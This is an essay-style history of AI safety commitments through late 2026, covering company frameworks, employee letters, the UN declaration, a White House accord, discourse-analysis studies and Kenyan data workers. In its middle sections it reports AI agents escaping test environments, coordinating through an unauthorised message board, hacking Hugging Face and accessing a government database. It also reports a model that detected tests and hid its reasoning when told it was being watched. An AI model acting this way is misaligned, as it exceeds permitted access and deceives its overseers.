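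Some of the record fits this defence. Google DeepMind's most recent revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, and Meta's strengthened 13 and weakened 11. But learning does not explain the silence very well, because a company that has found a better test has a good reason to say so. Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its thresholds and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The earlier threshold had given a doubling of the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024 as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the new one refers only to "historical rates".

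New provisions about competitors fit the defence even less well. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets it consider how much risk it would add compared with its competitors when deciding whether to release a model. A developer learns nothing about the safety of its own model from a rival's carelessness, but caution then puts it at a greater competitive disadvantage, so these provisions are what one would expect under the competitive explanation.

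Fear of legal liability might also lead companies to promise less, but there is little sign of this so far. Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, 78% of traced changes weakened a commitment, compared with 72% afterwards. However, companies had expected the law for months, and both figures are based on only a few revisions.

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the dates of framework revisions with the dates of other events. If companies are learning, revisions would be expected to follow new findings about safety, but if their standards are eroding, revisions would be expected to follow competitors' releases. Nobody has yet published such a comparison. Release dates are public, but outsiders usually don't know when a company learned something from its own tests. To show that it revised its framework for good reasons, a company would have to publish its test findings and their dates.

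## July to December 2026: Agent incidents and a second round of commitments

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of the environments where OpenAI was testing them and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Governments and developers had loosened their commitments over much of the previous eighteen months, but in the five months after the breach they made new ones, including a White House accord, two international declarations and a delay to Anthropic's next model.

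Other companies also admitted to incidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Meta disclosed a testing incident too, and Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*, a Lithuanian news report, adds Google to the list. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Companies rarely volunteer embarrassing facts about their products, so their reports of these incidents are credible, but outsiders do not know how many others the companies missed or kept to themselves.

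### A letter with one request

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Their only request was for the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet or request anything from their employers.

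The signatories argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. According to Fortune (2026), a solution would have to verify that a slowdown is happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) put the total at 1,386 on 6 October. About 82% of the October signatories had therefore signed by the day of publication. The organisers had evidently collected most of the names in private, and few more people signed during the ten weeks of alarming news that followed.

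The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* points out that the letter appeared days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack. The attack probably did not prompt the letter, which does not mention it, and gathering more than a thousand names at rival companies probably took longer than a few days. It may have persuaded some people to sign.

The employees who signed the letter included company leaders. Its website, Pacing the Frontier (2026), lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and four of his co-founders. It also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. These were elite actors, but most of the other thousand or so signatories probably were not. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination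 to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Encode had sponsored California's SB 1047 under its earlier name.

The wording suited people who disagreed with one another. The blogger thezvi thinks it attracted so many signatures because the drafters used "pacing" rather than a pause, asked only for preparation, and did not spell out how bad things could get. In a personal comment on the website, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to slow the race together for humanity to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because planning was better than panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI developer, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

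OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter within a day. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* argued that the government should have intervened before the companies started an arms race, and that the signatories must have known an administration hostile to international collaboration would ignore them.

### Amodei's essay and OpenAI's pauses

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and published a post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reported that the post had more than 172 million views. Evan Hubinger, who had defended Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

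Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. He warned that within a year a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to write safety standards together and promised to bring outside monitors into Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, quickly agreed with him.

OpenAI had already slowed down once, in August, when it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because a new model, Astra, had turned out to be extremely good at hacking. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) calls the pause admirable and expensive. But she adds that the people testing Astra then told OpenAI they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Astra had recognised about half of the tests as tests, and had written down much less of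 its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. It said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard. By late November it had released new versions of Astra and another model, Sol, as thezvi notes.

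These two pauses are the best evidence that the discoveries of 2026 changed a developer's behavior, since each came soon after OpenAI learned something specific about its own models. OpenAI alone decided when to end each pause.

### Did the employees lead their executives?

At Anthropic, at least, employees who backed the July letter were publicly stating a view their leaders already held. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that the company had argued in early June, almost two months before the letter, that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development. Amodei then signed the letter himself. Another signatory, Stephanie Chan of Google, noted in her comment that "many prominent leaders in AI have publicly supported the ability to slow down". If the letter had forced executives to change course, we would expect them to have resisted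 it first, as Google resisted its staff over Project Maven.

The letter seems to have had more influence on how executives talked. In June Anthropic wrote of slowing or pausing. By September Amodei and Altman were both saying that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", which is nearly the letter's title. Amodei may have helped to choose that title, so the phrase could have been his originally. Even so, the letter probably made it easier for him to use. People can easily suspect a chief executive who calls for a slowdown of trying to hold back his rivals, but it is harder to suspect this of a thousand people who work for those rivals.

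Senior people at both Google and Meta signed the letter, but as far as the press reported, neither company joined OpenAI and Anthropic in endorsing it. Neither company signed the Paris Call in November either. This suggests that employees' signatures were not enough to persuade a reluctant company.

Coxon may have had more effect on timing than all the signatories together. He had no authority over Anthropic and had just left it, yet Amodei, its chief executive, published an essay on the same danger within days. Amodei may already have had a draft, since a few days is not long to write such an essay and arrange for outside monitors. An early dated copy would show whether Coxon hurried him.

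### Twenty-two leaders at the United Nations

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a declaration on frontier AI. Leaders from 20 countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 people, two of them Finnish. The Finnish announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives the figure of 20 countries. News reports differ. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) gives "more than 20 countries", and the Greek site Enikos' *AI* gives 22.

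The leaders called on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the declaration is not binding and specifies no thresholds. Asking companies for mandatory testing is also odd, since only a government can make a test mandatory.

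The declaration does not call for a slowdown. According to Enikos, Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a body inside the UN system, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He left the body's form open so that nobody would reject it merely for belonging to the UN.

Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that he and Stubb had acted in response to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). This is good evidence that people at the companies, whom he did not name, influenced him, because a prime minister gains little by admitting that he acted on the concerns of an industry he wants to oversee. The declaration also cites warnings from "leading scientists and executives", and recent cases of AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. Albanese signed it two days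 before he told the public about the Australian database, which he may already have known about.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. The next day Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 September France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the council against drifting towards global governance.

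According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. But few of the countries that signed the declaration had companies building the models it covered.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, a week after his speech at the UN, Trump hosted the heads of American AI companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

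Infosecurity Magazine describes the accord's four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Staff check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
- **An external auditor.** An independent outsider assesses the same controls.
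- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensure that the company acts on them.

Like the 2023 pledges, the accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for breaking it, but it adds outside audits. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* argues that the promises hardly go beyond what the companies were already doing. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access".

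The accord fits Trump's earlier positions better than it appears to. In early June, before the Hugging Face breach, he had signed an executive order setting up voluntary evaluations of frontier models and early government access to them. He rejected international control at the UN, and the accord contains none. Its most surprising statement is that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

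The companies may also have wanted the accord to protect them from competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Amodei had said that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver before companies could coordinate the pace of frontier development. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued over an alleged agreement to make their products worse and improve them more slowly.

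The accord says the companies "will meet regularly" to establish safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests that if this sentence works as a waiver, it could be the most important part of the document. It may well not work as one. Trump's signature may reassure companies that his own officials will leave them alone, but it probably would not stop a court from hearing someone else's lawsuit.

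### The case against slowing down

Trump dismissed the September warnings of catastrophe as "a hoax". He mainly cited competition with China, saying "whoever wins with AI wins". Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, agreed that rushing into regulation would make the United States lose the race, and thought the industry could regulate itself. Supporters of pacing answer that both countries could slow down under an agreement with inspections, like a nuclear arms treaty. Nobody has negotiated one, although the United States and China did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents that September.

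Vice President JD Vance made a better point when he said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." The executives did not need a law or a treaty to stop training their own models. Rodriguez blames competition for their reluctance, but OpenAI paused twice in two months without any agreement. Companies evidently had more freedom to slow down, at least for a few weeks, than they admitted.

Others distrusted the executives' motives. The magazine National Review acknowledged that they might know of troubling developments they had not revealed, but thought Amodei and Altman would benefit if regulation protected their position as market leaders. The libertarian Cato Institute preferred self-regulation. Cato's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called a voluntary framework that the White House and leading companies had released "in many ways a positive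 step", but one that left questions unanswered.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had the clearest commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, because developers train their models on Nvidia's chips. He could sign the accord because nothing in it would make anyone buy fewer chips. According to a passing remark by thezvi, Trump intervened in late November to reinstate Huang at Nvidia after the market had fallen sharply. If so, Trump had reasons to protect the AI boom that had little to do with China.

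### YouTube creators and the Paris Call

On 3 October more than 60 online creators launched a campaign called Team Human. The statement on its website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign wants governments to track the specialised chips that train AI, restrict when and how companies build new systems, and set up an inspectorate like the one for nuclear technology. These demands go much further than the employees' letter.

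The creators, who include the science channel Kurzgesagt and the engineer Mark Rober, have more than 300 million subscribers between them, though Diario TI cautions that this is not the number of separate people or of supporters. The creators were outsiders to these decisions, but they had help from an insider, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement. It supported the launch and promised to deliver the signatures to legislators. It also sponsors some creators' videos about AI safety, though the campaign says nobody received money for joining.

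Team Human began four days after the accord, so the campaign cannot have caused the accord. Its organisers relied heavily on insiders' statements, telling visitors that the heads of all four leading AI companies wanted a slowdown and that more than 1,300 of those companies' employees had asked for help with one. The executives spoke out first, and the popular campaign followed. The campaign cites a poll in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, so many people may already have shared its aims.

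French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next round of commitments. On 9 November, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI, Synthesia and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. They promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required both.

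France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the call in Paris. All except France were among the 20 countries that had signed the UN declaration, and the other 15 did not sign the call. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call had no means of enforcement, and the signatories did not agree on a common limit to the risks they would take.

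### The midterm elections and proposals for limits

Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections on 3 November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* predicted that the incoming Democratic Congress would scrutinise technology companies more closely and revive efforts to pass safety rules, which could lead to a clash with Trump.

On 22 November Pachocki proposed in a post that AI companies agree on limits and not cross them until researchers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He thought AI could start to speed up its own development as early as 2027. Altman called Pachocki's post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

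Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. One takes the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, finds their geometric mean, and divides 1 by the result:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Their product is 1/512, whose cube root is 1/8, so the perplexity is 8. A better model that gave each word twice the probability would score 4. A common limit might therefore be a score that no company would go below until researchers reached the milestone.

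American laws identify powerful models by the number of computing operations used to train them, and so miss improvements in training methods. Perplexity would reflect many of them. But scores are comparable only if companies test on the same text and divide it the same way, and later training can make a model far more capable without improving its score. Pachocki proposed adding other measurements, but did not say what the initial limit should be or when it should take effect. According to thezvi, OpenAI published how its perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same.

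On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Business Standard reports that he described this as a first step to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Outsiders cannot easily check either promise, because they don't know when a training run starts and Anthropic decides which of its models advance the frontier.

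In an essay published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI could surpass human intelligence, with new safeguards required before systems passed each threshold. They argued that people might be unable to understand or challenge the decisions of a much more intelligent system, even one designed to follow instructions. They also wanted common standards so companies that spent longer on safety would not lose out to faster rivals.

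### What drove the new commitments

If the incidents caused these commitments, they should have left traces in the texts.

| Step | Reference to AI systems breaking into real systems |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter, 28 July | None |
| UN leaders' declaration, 21 September | Cites recent cases |
| White House accord, 29 September | Companies should ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
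| Team Human statement, 3 October | None, though one creator gave the July breach as the reason for signing |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Macron listed better sharing of alerts about serious incidents among its aims |
| Anthropic's delay, 30 November | Amodei denied that a security incident had prompted it |

The incidents clearly influenced the documents that governments signed, which are mostly about testing, reporting and security. The calls to slow AI down came instead from a worry about AI that speeds up its own development. The employees, Pachocki and Amodei all shared this worry, and Anthropic had raised it before the July breach, though the breach probably brought the calls a larger audience. Amodei's denial of an incident is consistent with this account, but it is weak evidence because a company might deny an incident whether or not there was one.

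Commercial interest explains what the companies were willing to sign. The accord required little of them, and they had reasons to prefer predictable rules. Fortune reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency, and that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. The common standards OpenAI wanted would also protect it from faster rivals. But commercial interest poorly explains the pauses and the delay, which gave competitors time to catch up. Amodei described the delay as proactive, so the policy Anthropic had rewritten in February probably did not require it.

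Antitrust law affected how the companies slowed down more than whether they wanted to. It gave them a reason to seek the government's approval before making any agreement with each other. It may also help explain why the firmest steps of these months, OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay, were ones a company could take alone.

The evidence for electoral pressure is thinner. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms. At the time, House Democrats were demanding that Congress cancel its recess to pass AI rules, and Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, was proposing a compulsory "kill switch". A voluntary accord would have been an easy way to respond to both, but no public record shows that Trump saw it that way. The election may even have delayed binding rules. In June House Democrats signalled that they would oppose a federal bill requiring regular outside audits, partly because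 they didn't want to give Republicans a win before the election, according to Transformer.

The companies made their boldest proposals within a month of the Democrats' victory, as one would expect if they feared legislation. But a company trying to prevent a law would normally offer something weaker than the law, and no American law limits how capable a model may become. Pachocki had also signed the July letter months before the election.

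### Deadlines for the accord

On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met the companies that had signed the accord, and the White House announced dates for carrying it out. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for monitoring their models. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. By then each company also "will aim" to have had its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

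These deadlines make parts of the accord, such as the promise to hire an auditor by December 31, much easier to check than most voluntary commitments. The auditor's job is less clear, because a company could hire one a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. None of the announced deadlines requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

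## Whose words and actions the histories record

Most of the evidence about AI safety commitments comes from people who wanted to publish it. Chief executives write essays, ministers issue statements and campaigners release open letters, so their stated aims are easy to find. Contract workers and employees bound by secrecy leave far fewer records. A historian who forgets this may conclude that the people with the fullest records had the most influence.

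### How discourse analysis works

An analyst first chooses a body of texts, called a corpus, preferably by a rule fixed in advance. She then codes it by labelling passages according to how the author defines the problem, whom they expect to act and which responses they treat as reasonable. She compares the labels across authors or dates, then relates the patterns to power by asking who gains if readers accept a given view of the problem.

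A sentence such as "Developers should test their models for dangerous abilities before release" places the problem in the model, makes the developer responsible for finding it, and gives regulators and the public no role. One such sentence means little, but if most official documents of a period follow the same pattern, the officials who wrote them probably found the idea of government inspectors strange.

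Pérez-Urbina, who studied AI executives, looked for what he calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He used twelve codes for the doctrine and ten for how authors respond to worries about AI. A sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to everyone, for example, gets one code for predicting a utopia and another for treating technology as the driver of progress. He then counted codes per thousand words and gave each a weight of 1 or 2. If P is the weighted total for the doctrine and A the total against it, then

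adherence = P − A

balance = the smaller of P and A ÷ (P + A)

In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress, with a weight of 2, and four that put efficiency first, with a weight of 1. The rates are three and two per thousand words, so these sentences add 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 to P. Responses to critics add another 2, which makes P 10. If A is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. Balance ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

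The scores depend on what the analyst decided to count, so they are less objective than they look. An executive adds to A by admitting a worry of his own, and to P by mentioning that other people are worried. Pérez-Urbina treats the scores as a rough guide to which passages deserve a closer reading, which seems right.

Discourse analysis is good at showing which options seemed reasonable to a group. In one of the 14 texts Pérez-Urbina studied, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen acknowledged no concerns. In each of the other 13, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical fix. Readers who meet this pattern often enough may come to see more technology as the natural answer to harm from technology, and a decision not to build something as eccentric.

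The method cannot show by itself that anyone's words caused a decision. In 2020 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published an article calling for AI regulation, which scored as slightly sceptical of the doctrine. His article for the Paris summit in February 2025 scored as strongly in favour, and Google dropped its pledge against weapons work that same month. The new language may have made the new policy easier to adopt, or competition may have changed both. Pérez-Urbina makes no claim about effects. Choosing between these explanations would require process-tracing evidence, such as dated internal drafts.

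What people say also does not reliably predict what they do. The text most critical of the doctrine was Dario Amodei's speech at Bletchley about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic later gave up that policy's central promise.

### How the choice of texts shapes the result

Pérez-Urbina listed 19 people, chosen for their direct power over how companies fund, build and release AI. Most were heads or technology chiefs of leading companies, or partners in venture capital firms. He accepted only book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts of at least 750 words, then kept the people who had written most, which left seven people with two texts each. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk were excluded because they had published nothing eligible, although Hassabis had been negotiating safety conditions since 2014.

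Three of the remaining seven are venture capitalists, whose firms signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. The study had narrowed to powerful people who write essays. A few contrasting texts are still enough to support its finding that they disagree with one another. The finding that most of them grew more enthusiastic about technology is weaker because it rests on two texts per person. Sam Altman's appeared only two months apart, one in a newspaper and one on his own website. Pérez-Urbina warns that differences between a person's texts may reflect the audience more than a change of mind.

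*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) covers a wider range of views but uses only one text from each of three camps. It uses a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, for those who fear extinction; a manifesto by Andreessen for those who want faster development; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru set up after leaving Google, for critics of present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of each text, including who wins and loses in the future it describes and whether people can still change course.

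They concluded that all three texts are deterministic. MIRI expects AI to destroy humanity unless governments stop its development, Andreessen expects prosperity unless regulators get in the way, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities take control of it. But each prediction is conditional, so people still have a choice. People write manifestos to persuade readers that a choice is urgent, so anyone who studies manifestos will find urgent choices in them. Meeting minutes or technical standards would probably have given quite a different picture.

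Only the DAIR text, from 2022, came out before the White House pledge, and the MIRI text is from 2025. These documents therefore cannot have shaped most of the early commitments, although the ideas in them are older. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 318 opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023, and studied the 74 that were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people in business 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and people in business wrote the other four together. The gap between academics and politicians was wider among the 42 pieces that were mainly about risk, of which academics wrote 22 and politicians three. None of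 the politicians, non-governmental organisations or computer scientists wrote about long-term or existential dangers.

Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics were leading the debate. Academics did write most of it, but the study did not measure whether others followed their lead. Opinion pages suit professors, who have the time and standing to get published there, while politicians can speak in parliament or draft bills. The researchers also note that the important regulatory decisions were being made at the European level, where a Swedish newspaper may have little influence.

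The Swedish study had no separate category for unions and would have counted any union article under non-governmental organisations, so its results cannot show whether workers took part. The three coders each read a different share of the articles, so the study has no measure of how often they would have agreed. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, but her colleagues coded those.

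More data does not necessarily solve the problem. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find themes in 371,312 newspaper articles and nearly 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, and conducted 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals. They found people arguing over how developers should create AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. Most of the professionals had no authority over safety policy, so this was not a study of elites.

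But the newspapers were in English, and the interviewers recruited people attending AI events on LinkedIn. They spoke to managers, data scientists and researchers. None of the interviewees lived in Africa, and none was listed as a data labeller. Despite its size, the corpus contains little about some of the people who train AI.

### What different people leave behind

| Who | What often survives | What often does not |
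|---|---|---|
| Executives | Essays, speeches, biographies based on long interviews | Board discussions, early drafts, calls to ministers |
| Ministers and officials | Speeches, official summaries of meetings | What each side asked for in the room |
| Employees | Open letters, leaked messages, resignation posts | Confidential complaints, objections made to a manager |
| Campaigners | Petitions, press releases, polls | Private lobbying, campaigns that failed early |
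| Contract workers | Lawsuits, testimony under changed names | Anything a non-disclosure agreement covers |

Executives and ministers leave the most words, but their record often lacks what historians most need. Nobody has published the drafts of the White House commitments, and there are two incompatible accounts of who suggested a British summit when Rishi Sunak met the chief executives in May 2023. Biographies and memoirs fill some of these gaps, but only years later. The public record may therefore give too much weight to the reasons elites gave in public and too little to those they discussed in private.

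A signed letter is also easier to study than a confidential complaint, regardless of their effects. The employees who wrote *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* wanted attention and got it. The public knows of the OpenAI whistleblowers' complaint to America's financial regulator partly because a senator wrote about it. If a regulator settles such a complaint quietly, a later change in company policy may look like the executives' own idea.

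### Data workers in Kenya

Contract data workers are an extreme case of people missing from the records. They label images and text to train AI models and check what the models produce, and some of this work makes models safer. *Versteckte Kosten von KI*, an interview by the German news site netzpolitik.org with the Kenyan labour organiser Joan Kinyua, credits colleagues of hers with a decisive part in making ChatGPT safer. Its introduction says they classified violent material for the language model behind the chatbot. Kinyua labelled street scenes for self-driving cars. She had assumed the pictures came from the United States until she visited Berlin and recognised the buses.

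Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day labelling pornography for an AI data company, then worked a second job sexting with strangers as the human behind AI "sex bots". Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, of which Kinyua is president. The association wants better pay, mental health care and an end to non-disclosure agreements that Koebler calls "draconian". Many of the speakers at one of its largest events, in Nairobi in early 2026, did not give their full names.

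The workers have good reason to be careful. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a woman, under the pseudonym Grace, who worked in Nairobi for Sama, an American outsourcing firm. She helped train AI for Meta, including its camera glasses, and earned about $230 a month before tax after more than a decade at Sama. In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper revealed that the glasses were recording intimate scenes. Grace says managers then began looking for the leaker and warned, "if we find you, we are going to deal with you."

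In April Sama announced that it was cutting more than 1,000 jobs because Meta was ending its contract. Grace says staff heard that Meta was ending it because of the newspaper story. Neither company answered Arends's request for comment, so this explanation rests on what workers say managers told them, and Meta may have had other reasons.

If Grace is right, the exposure embarrassed the client and the workers in Nairobi lost their jobs, whereas Google gave up a military contract after its employees embarrassed it with the leaks about Project Maven. Google's employees had far more bargaining power, since even inexperienced AI specialists at the time could earn more than a hundred times Grace's salary.

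Data workers have organised. *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge's documentary about conditions at Sama, covers the founding of the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. The Data Labelers Association followed in 2025. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers have sought accountability for what they describe as exploitative conditions. Radio Generation, a Kenyan broadcaster, reports a proposal to make AI companies and outsourcing firms meet local standards for workers' safety and wellbeing.

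In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted a treaty on work arranged through digital platforms. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) confirms that it covers data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi and delivery work. The vote was 406 to 8. The American government voted against it and the British government abstained, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026).

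Days before the vote, a coalition that included the Data Labelers Association published its demands. HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026) and The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* (2026) list them, so we can compare some with the treaty.

| What the coalition wanted | What the treaty contains |
|---|---|
| Employee status for all platform workers | Governments must ensure correct classification, based mainly on the facts of the work |
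| Protection from opaque automated management | Platforms must disclose automated decisions and offer human review |
| Pay for all hours worked, plus expenses | Employees must get at least the minimum wage and expenses; governments need only consider a minimum wage for others |
| Work without risk to physical or mental health | A safe and healthy working environment, whatever the worker's status |

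The coalition demanded employee status for platform workers but did not get it. Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* says the treaty does not presume that platform workers are employees and expressly recognises that some are self-employed. National Law Review suggests that the minimum wage covers every platform worker, but Human Rights Watch describes a narrower rule, and Mondaq says the treaty only encourages adequate pay for workers who are not employees.

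The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. Even there, it may not help people like Grace, because Sama employs its staff directly instead of offering them tasks through a platform. But the treaty defines a platform broadly, so one could argue that it covers them.

### Why few people called this AI safety

The main safety commitments deal with harm from finished models, such as help with weapons or biased decisions, and barely cover harm to the people who make the models. Developers' contracts also put these workers on suppliers' payrolls. According to Arends, Meta said that Sama was the employer, while Sama said it complied with Kenyan law. Even the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 exclude contractors.

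Data workers also presented their demands mainly as labour rights and took them to labour bodies. This made sense because unions have votes at the ILO, whereas they complained that Sunak had shut them out of the Bletchley summit. A historian should not relabel a campaign about pay and contracts as an AI safety campaign just to make the history more inclusive.

The boundary is still hard to defend in places. Classifying violent material so that a chatbot will not reproduce it is safety work under any broad definition. The treaty's rules on automated management also deal with harm that software causes and, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, will bind the countries that ratify them. If a minister had announced the same rules at an AI summit, people would probably have counted them as an AI safety commitment. What counts as safety therefore depends partly on who makes the demand and where, and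 a search for "AI safety" will miss much of what data workers asked for.

### The argument over studying elites

Pérez-Urbina defends his focus on executives on the grounds that they directly control money and development, and a similar defence works for a history of commitments. Altman, Amodei and Sunak could choose whether to sign, but Grace could not. Interviewing data labellers in Nairobi is unlikely to help us learn why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Holding executives to account also requires a careful record of what they promised.

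The people who choose between options rarely create all of them. A company can promise the White House that it will guard against harmful uses partly because someone has already taught its models to recognise harmful material. Engineers and outside researchers had to invent tests for dangerous abilities before a company could promise to run them. A historian who studies only the signing of a commitment leaves these people out, and makes it seem as if the executive chose freely among ideas that nobody had to develop.

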